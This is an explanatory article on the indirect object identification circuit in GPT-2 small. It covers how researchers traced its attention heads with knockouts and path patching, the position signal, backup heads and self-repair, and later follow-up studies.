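# The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small as 2023's benchmark of complete explanation

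## The model, the task and the situation in 2023

The indirect object identification circuit is a group of components inside GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Together they are mostly responsible for how the model completes one kind of sentence. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how it does this, from the input words to the output. Their explanation names 26 components of the model. To their knowledge, it was the largest attempt to reverse-engineer, from end to end, something a language model does naturally. The five researchers worked at Redwood Research, a non-profit that does AI safety research.

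The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to understand neural networks by taking apart the computation inside them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. The comparison is fair because nobody writes the program inside a neural network. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the predictions are good, and the resulting method comes with no description. Elhage and colleagues had studied toy models with at most two layers and much of the usual machinery removed. They thought that fully reverse-engineering realistic models, such as the 96-layer GPT-3, was still a very long way off. GPT-2 small falls between these toy models and GPT-3. It was tiny by the standards of 2022, but it is a real language model that does many things besides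 the task under study.

### GPT-2 small

A language model of this type assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained the model on slightly over eight million web pages, about 40 gigabytes of text, which they gathered by following links from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes' worth of karma (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). The model learned to find indirect objects by predicting this ordinary web text, without being taught that task, and in this sense the behaviour is natural.

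Radford and colleagues gave 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) for the smallest of their four models and 1,542 million for the largest. The 117 million was a counting error, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* gives 124 million instead. *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an online calculator, gives an exact total of 124,439,808. About 38.6 million of those turn tokens into numbers, 28.3 million belong to the attention heads, and 56.7 million belong to the feed-forward layers, usually called MLPs. All 26 components in the circuit are attention heads, which account for less than a quarter of the model's parameters.

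GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each layer has 12 attention heads followed by one MLP. What connects them is the residual stream. For every token in the text the model keeps a list of 768 numbers, which starts out as a code for the token plus a code for its position. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back in:

new stream = old stream + outputs of the 12 heads + output of the MLP

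Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the original code and everything that earlier layers have added. Whatever a head in layer 2 writes there stays available to a head in layer 9, unless some component in between erases it. Any early component can therefore influence any later one directly, and an explanation of the model has to identify which of these many possible routes carry the information.

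Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position in the text to another; an MLP works on each position separately. A head does its job in two parts. At each position it computes a "query" from the stream there and compares it with a "key" from that position and every earlier one. The better the match, the larger the attention weight, and the weights add up to one. The head then takes a "value" from each of those positions, averages the values using the weights, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. In symbols, the output at position i is

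h(x)_i = W_O × Σ_j A_ij × W_V × x_j

where x_j is the stream at position j, A_ij is the attention that position i pays to position j, and W_V and W_O are matrices fixed in training. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts are separable. The queries and keys settle where a head takes information from, and the value and output matrices settle what it copies. A researcher can therefore study them one at a time. The standard label for a head gives its layer and then its number, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

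After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

The last word of the example sentence is "to". The stream at that position starts out encoding only "to" and its place in the sentence, yet its final output favours "Mary", a word from near the beginning. Some attention head must have carried the name there, and something must have made it carry "Mary" rather than "John".

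### The task and its score

Wang and colleagues wanted a task that made linguistic sense and that a person could solve with a short rule. In indirect object identification, or IOI, an opening clause introduces two people, and in the main clause one of them gives something to the other. The rule is to answer with the name that is not the subject of the main clause, which in practice is the name that has appeared only once. The paper labels the names by role: IO is the indirect object (Mary), S1 is the first occurrence of the subject (the first "John"), and S2 is the second.

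The test sentences came from 15 templates, such as "Then, B and A went to the PLACE. B gave a OBJECT to A". A program filled them at random from a list of 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common places and objects. Each template came in two versions, with the order of the first two names swapped, because otherwise always answering with the second name would have been right every time. Every name, place and object was exactly one token long, so the same position held the same kind of word in all the sentences from a template. These sentences are a narrow sample of English, and how far the explanation applies to other text is a separate question.

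The main measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56. It scored the correct name above the repeated one in 99.3% of them and gave the correct name a mean probability of 49%.

The last two figures look inconsistent at first, but they measure different things. Because of how the softmax works, a difference between two logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

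logit(IO) − logit(S) = ln( P(IO) / P(S) )

A difference of 3.56 therefore makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". If "Mary" gets 49%, "John" gets about 1.4%, and roughly half of the probability is left for other words that could follow "gave a drink to", such as "the" or "her". GPT-2 small almost always ranks the correct name above the other one, but it predicts with much less certainty that a name comes next.

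Anything in the model that makes names in general more likely at this point raises both logits equally, so it cancels out of the logit difference. An explanation of the 3.56 therefore covers the choice between Mary and John, but not why either name was a candidate. The logit difference is useful because it can be divided among the model's components. The final stream is the sum of all the components' outputs, and the step from stream to logits is close to linear (only the rescaling is nonlinear), so researchers can estimate how much each head contributed directly to the 3.56.

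### Circuits and knockouts

A model can usefully be described as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output becomes another's input. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a part of that graph responsible for some behaviour. Earlier researchers, working on image models, had used the word for something finer, with individual features as the nodes (directions in the model's internal space that mean something to a person). Here the nodes are whole attention heads at particular token positions, so the same head can belong to the circuit at the word "to" and be outside it everywhere else.

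To test their circuit, Wang and colleagues had to run it on its own, so they switched off the attention heads outside it and fed sentences through what remained. They call switching off the heads a knockout. If the logit difference persists after the knockout, the circuit can do the task by itself.

The team found that switching off a head by setting its output to zero gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value. A head may write roughly the same large number into the stream whatever the sentence, and later layers may have adjusted to that constant in training. Setting it to zero then removes no information about Mary or John, but it gives the later layers an input unlike any in training, and the resulting damage has nothing to do with the head's part in the task.

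"Interpretability in the Wild" used mean ablation, which replaces an attention head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. This removes the information that varies between those sentences and keeps what is constant. If a head outputs a name, the average no longer identifies any particular name but still indicates that a name belongs there.

The results depend on which reference sentences are averaged, and the team chose the wrong ones at first. They averaged over the IOI sentences themselves, all of which repeat a name, so the average still contained the information that a name was repeated. Knocking out the heads that detect repetition therefore had almost no effect, which made those heads look unimportant when they were not. The published version averages over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store,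 Alice gave a drink to". These have the same grammar, but no name repeats and there is no single right answer. The team also averaged within each template separately, because the fifth word may be a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, and averaging over both would blur grammatical information unrelated to the task.

Wang and colleagues knocked out only attention heads. The MLPs, the rescaling steps and the initial coding of tokens ran as usual in every experiment, so the reported performance of "the circuit" is that of the chosen heads together with these components.

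### From preprint to conference

Wang and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in November 2022 and presented it in May 2023 at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. (The abstract in the conference's listing of *Interpretability in the Wild* has 28 heads, not 26.)

GPT-4 came out between the two dates, in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 is a transformer, like GPT-2, but withheld its size, the rest of its architecture, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. Fortune (2023) reported complaints about this, including a tweet by Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI, who said OpenAI could no longer be considered open.

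In *The Truth Behind OpenAI's Silence On GPT-4*, Anirudh VK repeated speculation that GPT-4 consisted of eight models of 220 billion parameters each. That would make it about 14,000 times the size of GPT-2 small, but the figure is only a rumour. Lack of access arguably came before size as an obstacle to repeating the IOI work on GPT-4. Knockouts require reading and overwriting the values inside a model as it runs, which anyone could do by downloading GPT-2 small, but which researchers outside OpenAI could not do with GPT-4.

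Researchers wanted a complete explanation partly because watching what a model does not show enough about how it works. Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that developers and users keep finding capabilities, some of them harmful, in models that are already years old. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023) raised the concern that outputs alone might not reveal whether a model relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception. Bowman warned in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) that models' explanations of their own behaviour can be systematically misleading, so asking the model is not a reliable alternative.

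Bowman wrote that, as of early 2023, no technique could satisfactorily explain what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using when it produced an output. He thought any precise explanation was bound to be too complex for a human to understand because the models had hundreds of billions of connections. This has changed less than one might have hoped. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the existing methods as giving partial explanations of relatively simple processes.

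The IOI paper was an obvious response to that pessimism, since it offered an explanation of a real model's behaviour, with measurements. Wang and colleagues presented it as evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large models is feasible. They also conceded that GPT-2 small was orders of magnitude smaller than the best models of the day, which did not yet include GPT-4.

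## Tracing the circuit back from the answer

### Choosing the task

The Redwood team picked indirect object identification (IOI) largely because they expected to be able to explain it. They wanted a crisp, algorithmic behaviour because they thought a model was more likely to perform a task with a few discrete steps using discrete components, and using one circuit instead of many overlapping ones. They called this kind of work "streetlight interpretability", after the idea of searching where the light is good. They acknowledged that choosing tasks this way favours behaviours that are easy to interpret, and they suspected that most of what a language model does comes from many correlations that each contribute a little. Success on IOI is therefore weak evidence about how hard a typical behaviour would be to explain.

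While the paper was still in preparation, Redwood asked the public to suggest more tasks. The request, *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2*, asked for behaviours that occur in ordinary training text, that a simple rule describes, and where GPT-2 small follows the rule. IOI did well on the last two conditions but was "less ideal" on the first, because it is hard to pick out exactly which sentences in the training text involve it. Acronyms are easier to pick out, because a short search pattern finds every place where a capitalised phrase comes before an opening bracket and its initials.

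Generating the sentences from 15 templates avoided this problem. All the templates join the first two names with "and", and all but two, which end in "said to", describe someone giving something. The main method of the search reused the three-name sentences that supplied the averages for knockouts. It paired each test sentence with one of them, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to".

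### Path patching

A knockout shows how much a head matters in total, but it does not show how. Head 9.9 might write "Mary" into the output itself, or it might only influence a later head that does. Wang and colleagues needed to tell these apart, so they developed path patching. It replaces the signal along one route, from a sending head to a chosen receiver, with the signal from the partner sentence. This takes four runs of the model, which they call forward passes:

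1. Run the model on the partner sentence and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original sentence and record the same things.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but hold every head at its output from pass 2, except the sender, which gets its output from pass 1. The MLPs and rescaling steps compute as usual. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original sentence one last time, give the receiver the input recorded in pass 3, and let everything after it compute normally. Read off the logit difference.

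Holding the other heads fixed in pass 3 blocks every route through them, leaving only the direct route along the residual stream and any routes through MLPs. If the logit difference falls a lot, these remaining routes were carrying information the task requires. The team averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Take the route from head 9.9 to the logits. The sender is 9.9 at the word "to", and the receiver is the final state of the residual stream at that word. On the original sentence, 9.9 mostly writes "Mary". On the partner sentence, it has only Anna, Tom and Lisa to choose from. In pass 3 the heads in layers 10 and 11 behave as if nothing had happened, and the final stream differs only by the change in 9.9's output and whatever the MLPs in layers 9 to 11 make of that change. Pass 4 is trivial here, since only the step from stream to logits comes after the receiver.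 Leaving aside the MLPs and the rescaling, the change in the logit difference is

(output of 9.9 on partner − output of 9.9 on original) · (W_U[Mary] − W_U[John])

where W_U[Mary] is the list of 768 numbers that the final matrix uses to score "Mary". The output on the partner sentence has nothing to do with either name, so on average its product with the second bracket should be close to zero. The result is roughly minus the amount by which 9.9 had been pushing "Mary" above "John".

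Swapping head 9.9's output and letting everything else recompute would give a less clear result, because the measurement would also include how later heads respond to the names that 9.9 writes.

### The heads that write the name

Wang and colleagues found it easiest to start at the logits and work backwards. They ran path patching from each head at the last word to the logits, and only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it, so these two heads had been reducing the model's preference for the right answer.

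The three helpful heads attend mainly to the correct name, with an average attention weight of 0.59. The team guessed that these heads copy whatever they attend to, and called them Name Mover Heads. In the first of two tests, over 500 samples, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit (the correlation was above 0.81). This is consistent with copying, but the test covered only names at their usual positions in IOI sentences.

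The other test did not depend on where the heads attend. The team took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, as though the head were attending only to that name. They then converted the result to logits. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the same name was among the top five tokens. All three Name Movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%. The evidence for these heads is the best in the paper because it covers both what they do in the sentences and what their fixed matrices would do with any name.

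Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names in much the same way, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. With the sign of their matrices reversed, they had a copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them Negative Name Mover Heads. The team speculated that these heads, which oddly work against the correct answer, help the model hedge, since a confident mistake produces a high loss in training.

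A year later, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gave a better account of 10.7 by studying the head on general web text. It found that when earlier layers are already predicting a word that appeared before, 10.7 attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. Given "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. This helps on most text, because repeating an earlier word is usually wrong. In IOI sentences, however, the right answer is a name that has already appeared, so 10.7 lowers the logit of the correct answer.

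To check how much of the head this explained, McDougall and colleagues replaced it with a stripped-down version that could only suppress copies. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from removing the head's direct effect, and concluded that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of that effect. When measured by absolute changes in loss (the penalty that training minimises), the figure is 45%. They also found that removing 10.7's direct effect changes GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall. That fits the hedging idea, but they list hedging as only one of several speculative reasons for such heads to form.

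### What steers the Name Movers

The Name Movers copy names in general, so something has to make them attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Other heads could influence a Name Mover through its queries, keys or values. Wang and colleagues did not pursue the values because the Name Movers seemed only to copy them. They also thought the keys at "Mary" were unlikely to help, since "Mary" appears before any name has repeated. That left the queries at the last word as the likely route.

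The team path-patched from every earlier head to the Name Movers' queries, and heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. Patching these four together made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The team named these four S-Inhibition Heads because they normally keep attention away from the subject.

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) found that a fast approximation to patching, which scores each connection separately, drops some of the four S-Inhibition Heads when limited to a small circuit. The heads work together, so each gets a low score individually even though the task depends on them.

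From the last word, the S-Inhibition Heads attend mostly to the second "John" (0.51 on average). What they pass on could take either of two forms. It could be the name itself, in effect "avoid John", which Wang and colleagues call the token signal. Or it could be a place, in effect "avoid the second name in the opening clause", which they call the position signal. In an ordinary IOI sentence the two always agree, so the team made altered sentences in which they come apart. Starting from "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it used three changes:

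- Replacing both names consistently ("When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave…") keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant.
- Swapping the first two names ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave…") keeps the token signal and reverses the position signal.
- Making Mary the giver ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave…") reverses both.

Combining these changes gives all six combinations of the two signals. For each one, the researchers took the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs from the altered sentence, inserted them into the run on the original, and let everything downstream recompute. They then fitted a simple sum to the results:

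logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

S_pos is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is reversed. S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. With both signals intact, the formula gives 2.31 + 0.99 = 3.30, against a measured 3.55. With the position reversed and the name intact, it gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, against a measured −0.99. So when the signals conflict, the position signal has the larger effect and the model prefers "John".

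| Position signal | Token signal | Measured logit difference | Fitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Original | Random | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| Original | Reversed | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| Reversed | Original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Reversed | Random | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 | −3.30 |

Wang and colleagues report an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference, which is good for a fit with two coefficients. But the measured value is higher than the fitted one in all six cases, by 0.28 on average. Adding a constant of 0.28 would leave both coefficients unchanged and cut the average error to about 0.10. A small preference for "Mary" therefore seems to remain however one changes the two signals, presumably because it reaches the output by another route.

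### Looking for the position signal in a single direction

The position signal has only two values in these sentences, so the model might represent it as a single number. That number would be a position along one direction in the space of the model's internal activity, with sentences that begin "Mary and John" at one end and those that begin "John and Mary" at the other. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023) searched for such a direction at the last word, between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers.

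They used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search. It takes two sentences with opposite name orders and adjusts a direction until swapping the model's value along it between them changes the prediction as if the names had traded places. They scored a swap by the fraction of the logit difference it removed. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher one.

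They ran the search in two places and got very different results. One was inside the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. They found a direction there that removed 46.7% of the logit difference, but swapping the MLP's entire activity, including this direction, raised the logit difference by 8%.

The MLP's shape explains this. It has 3,072 internal values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions have no effect on anything later. Part of the direction lay in those disconnected dimensions and varied with the name order. The rest could influence the output but was nearly constant across normal sentences. Swapping along the whole direction transferred the variation from the disconnected part to the influential part. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part, the effect fell from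 46.7% to 13.5%.

They give a toy network that shows how this is possible. It turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is just x. Only the third value carries the input to the output. Now take the values along the combined direction of the first two from a run on another input, x′. The hidden values become

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

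and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. The swap works perfectly, and an experimenter might conclude that the first two values had been carrying the input all along.

The other search, in the residual stream after layer 8, found a direction that passed further tests. This direction removed 140.7% of the logit difference and changed the model's choice of name in 74.8% of cases. Restricting it to the part that the Name Movers' queries can read still removed 127.5%. The full direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the Name Movers' attention between the two names, which was calculated separately (unrelated directions would score around 0.03). These results, which came from outside the original team, strongly support the position signal as a real part of the computation.

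Researchers disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word for the MLP result. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between misleading and genuine directions is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden values would swap the two. They argue that this does not apply to the real model, where the rotation would have to mix separate components. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues against the term. Either way, a successful intervention on the IOI task can mislead researchers about where the information normally is, and the MLP result looked suspicious because the circuit had already been mapped.

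### Back to the repeated name

The S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John", but the main signal they send is the position of the first. Some earlier head must have written that information at the second "John". Wang and colleagues therefore path-patched from each head at that word to the S-Inhibition Heads' values, and found four heads that mattered.

Two of these heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. The team called them Duplicate Token Heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after the first "John", which is "went" in the example. They behave like induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues had already described in toy models. If a text contains "John went" and later "John" again, an induction head attends from the second "John" to "went" and raises the probability that "went" comes next.

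An induction head can do this only if the position of "went" already contains a record that "John" came before it. Previous Token Heads provide that record by copying each word's identity forward one place. The team found two of them, heads 2.2 and 4.11, by path-patching to the induction heads' keys at the word after the first "John".

The researchers checked these heads independently on random text with no grammar or names. They generated sequences of 100 random tokens and repeated each sequence. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended more to the previous token than any other heads in the model. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for the induction pattern. So the labels describe what the heads do more generally, at least in terms of attention.

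In IOI sentences, though, the induction heads have an unexpected use. Predicting "went" after the second "John" would not help, but the S-Inhibition Heads get from them the information that "John" has occurred before, and where. When the team replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with the position reversed, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when it altered the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8% of that fall. The position signal evidently starts with these heads, but little of the token signal does.

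Wang and colleagues could not determine exactly what the position signal encodes. They expected it to encode mainly the distance between the two Johns. Lengthening the start of the sentence hardly changed the logit difference (from 3.56 to 3.57), which ruled out a dependence on absolute position but left other possibilities open.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a small extra network to break each attention layer's output into a few recognisable features. In layer 5, three features mattered for IOI, and all three responded to a repeated name according to whether its first occurrence came before or after "and". They then tested whether this position relative to "and" mattered, without using the extra network. At the second "John", they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 with outputs from sentences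 that had different names, filler text at the start and more filler between the two occurrences of the subject. Only the order relative to "and" stayed the same. This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of setting those outputs to zero. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved just 43%.

That is fairly decisive against the distance hypothesis. Since all 15 templates contain "and", the original experiments had no way of revealing this.

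Wang and colleagues added three more heads to the circuit on weaker grounds, after path patching to the S-Inhibition Heads' keys instead of their values. Head 0.10 attends from the second "John" to the first, but also to words in between, so they called it a fuzzy Duplicate Token Head. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 are fuzzy induction heads, and 5.8 gives the relevant word an attention weight of less than 0.1. By calling the heads "fuzzy", the team in effect admitted that their attention patterns are hard to read. They hypothesized that these three heads amplify the position signal, but offered little direct evidence for this.

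### Twenty-six heads, and out of how many

The Backup Name Mover Heads, the last class in the circuit, take over the copying when the Name Movers are knocked out.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Word after S1 | S1 | 2 |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | 3 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Word after S1 | 4 |
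| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last word | S2 | 4 |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last word | IO | 3 |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last word | IO | 2 |
| Backup Name Mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Last word | Varies | 8 |
| Total | | | | 26 |

From top to bottom, the table follows the flow of information when the model runs, while the method traces the circuit in the opposite direction. Early heads detect that "John" has repeated, middle heads carry this information to the last word, and late heads copy the other name.

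The count of 26 heads depends on where the researchers set the cutoff for including a head. For the backup heads, they set it at an effect of 2%, which they describe as arbitrary. The abstract of an earlier version, for a workshop at NeurIPS 2022, gives 28 heads. That version has the same seven classes but does not list the heads, so it is unclear which two the team later removed.

By 2026 the list of heads was familiar enough for a language model to recite much of it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a model's answer when asked what it knew about the IOI circuit. The S-Inhibition Heads and the three Name Movers in the answer are all correct, but heads 1.4 and 2.2 are wrongly listed as Duplicate Token Heads. An AI agent that "rediscovers" this circuit may therefore be partly remembering it.

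The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the 144 in GPT-2 small, but Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as 1.1% of the model's (head, token position) pairs. Their figure is smaller because it counts a head at each token position as a separate unit, in keeping with the definition of the circuit. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, used the same templates and got sentences of 14 to 20 tokens. Sentences of that length give 2,016 to 2,880 pairs, so 26 pairs are 0.9% to 1.3% of the total.

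The 1.1% figure fairly describes how small a target the team was searching for, since they had to find the right positions as well as the right heads. But it somewhat understates the size of the working part, because a longer sentence would lower the percentage without making the circuit any simpler.

The circuit's 26 heads hold about 5 million of the model's 124 million parameters, or 4%. But the team's tests switched off only the 118 heads outside the circuit, which hold about 23 million. Around 80% of the model's parameters were therefore still in use when the circuit did the task "on its own".

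The task requires far fewer than 26 heads. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) trained tiny models from scratch on a symbolic version of IOI. A one-layer model with two heads solved it perfectly, while one with a single head could not learn it. One head gathered information about the names, and the other suppressed the wrong answer. The comparison with GPT-2 small is loose because the symbolic version has no varied syntax and no other tasks competing for the same heads. Still, it suggests that much of the circuit's size comes from GPT-2 small's redundancy and its many other tasks rather than from the logic of the problem.

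### What the tracing left out

The largest gap is the MLPs, which hold nearly half of the parameters. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention because IOI mostly requires moving a name to the end of the sentence, but they also knocked out MLPs in a side check. Removing the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. Removing any one of the other eleven did little, but removing all eleven together lowered the difference from 3.56 to −1.1.

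GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to encode input words and to score output words, which is an awkward compromise, and the first MLP seems to recode each word into a more usable form. McDougall and colleagues deleted the original word codes from the residual stream just after this MLP and found that the model's average loss on web text fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers can work without those codes. This is also why the copy score starts from the stream after the first MLP.

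The team had no comparable account of the other eleven MLPs. Their results mean that the task needs these MLPs collectively but can do without any one of them. Path patching could not clarify their role, because it counts a route through an MLP as part of the direct route between two heads. An arrow from an S-Inhibition Head to a Name Mover may therefore include processing that the explanation leaves out. The omission could be more serious in other models. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda passes on a suggestion from Conmy, one of the paper's authors, to study GPT-Neo, a model of the same size that does IOI by combining MLPs.

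The researchers did not analyse layer norm either, which rescales the stream before each component reads it. They ignored it when measuring how strongly a head's output pointed towards a name. They also tried approximations that included it, but these were complicated and gave similar results.

The researchers also left two smaller gaps for lack of time. They did not check whether the Duplicate Token Heads' matrices copy positions, or trace the induction heads' unusual role down to the parameters. Their evidence for these heads was mainly attention patterns and the effects of patching, which is less than they had for the Name Movers.

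Finally, they could not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John". The fuzzy heads affect this through the keys, but that is only part of the explanation. Franco and Crovella later made some progress by splitting each attention score into 64 terms. When head 8.6 attends strongly to a word, the same six or so terms account for nearly all of the score. Tracing these terms back to their sources, they found a contribution from head 2.8, which attends to the verb (such as "gave") and is not among the original 26 heads. They did not determine what the signals mean. Their trace also agreed only partly with the original circuit. Even after they filtered it to its most frequent connections, just over half of its heads were on the 2022 list, and it recovered 69% of the heads on that list.

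## The backup heads

Most of the circuit's classes contain several heads that do much the same job, which made Wang and colleagues wonder whether they had missed some. To check, they simultaneously knocked out all three Name Mover Heads, which copy "Mary" to the output. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, which surprised the team because GPT-2 small should have lost most of its preference for "Mary" if the list of heads had been complete.

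The team then knocked out the Name Movers and again ran path patching from every head to the logits. The model still gave "Mary" the higher logit, but the main contributors were now several heads that had helped only slightly before. The two Negative Name Mover Heads, which normally lower the logit of the correct name, lowered it less, and one (10.7) now had a positive effect.

### Why the 5% is misleading

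The first round of path patching showed that the Name Movers contribute more to the right answer than any other heads. But researchers often judge a component by removing it and measuring how much worse the model does, and by that standard the Name Movers are responsible for 5% of the behaviour.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) resolves this kind of conflict by separating two quantities. A component's direct effect is how much the output changes when every other component keeps its normal value. Its total effect is how much the output changes when everything downstream recomputes. Path patching to the logits roughly measures the direct effect, and a knockout measures the total effect. For the Name Movers, the total effect is far smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because later components may depend on the missing one.

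A toy model from the same paper shows how this can happen. An input u goes to a component that outputs x = u. A later component adds f, so the final output is y = x + f. Now suppose an experimenter sets x to zero and y does not change. At least two designs would give this result:

- f is 0 when x = u, and u otherwise. The later component is a backup, and y = u with or without the first one.
- f = −x. The later component cancels the first, and y = 0 either way.

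Knocking out a component x has the same result whether x produces the whole effect in the intact model and another component replaces it after the knockout, or x's contribution never reaches the output at all. GPT-2 small seems to combine the two designs, since some later heads replace the Name Movers when they are knocked out, and the Negative Name Movers partly cancel the Name Movers' contribution in the intact model.

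Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the replacement directly in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, and raised the direct contribution of the eight backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68. The starting value and the percentage fall both differ from the 2022 figures, so the set-ups were evidently not identical. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

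They also removed the Name Movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups carry part of the repair. The further drop is only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' contribution had risen, presumably because other components compensated in turn.

This kind of compensation is generally called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, are fairly unworried about the problem it poses for people who look for circuits by removing components. They found that self-repair is usually incomplete on ordinary text. Because a few components matter far more than the rest, an important one should still stand out after losing a good part of its measured effect. But they accept that repair can be almost perfect on a narrow set of inputs, and IOI is such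 a case. A search that removed all three Name Movers together and measured only the total effect might well have discarded them.

### Choosing the eight

After the knockout, the heads that directly raised the logit difference included the S-Inhibition Heads. Wang and colleagues excluded heads already assigned to another class and kept the remaining heads with an effect above 2%, which left eight. They then looked at how these eight behave in the intact model.

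| Heads | Attend to | Write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Mostly IO, like the Name Movers | Mostly IO |
| 10.2, 11.9 | IO and S1 equally | Both names |
| 11.2 | S1 more than IO | Mostly S |
| 9.7 | S2 | "Negatively" |

The paper's main text describes head 9.7 differently, as a head that seems to track the subjects of clauses and copy S2. The two descriptions may be equivalent, since copying "John" raises John's logit and so lowers the logit difference.

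Only half of the backup heads resemble the Name Movers before the knockout, and two of the eight favour the wrong name or work against the right one. They are grouped by what they do after the Name Movers are knocked out. Wang and colleagues say that the exact choice of backups has little effect on the circuit's performance. That is reassuring about the circuit's score but less so about the explanation, because nearly a third of the circuit's 26 heads were chosen by an arbitrary cutoff.

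Gong and colleagues developed a more systematic way to find backups. They measure how much removing each head changes the model's output, first with the Name Movers present and then without them, and rank the heads by how much the change increases. This ranking places a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method they tried that uses only the intact model does so 67% of the time. They also prove that no score computed from the intact model one component at a time is guaranteed to find backups, because a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head.

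As a control, they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths. The documented backups then did no better than chance (40%), so these heads respond specifically to the loss of the Name Movers, not to damage in general.

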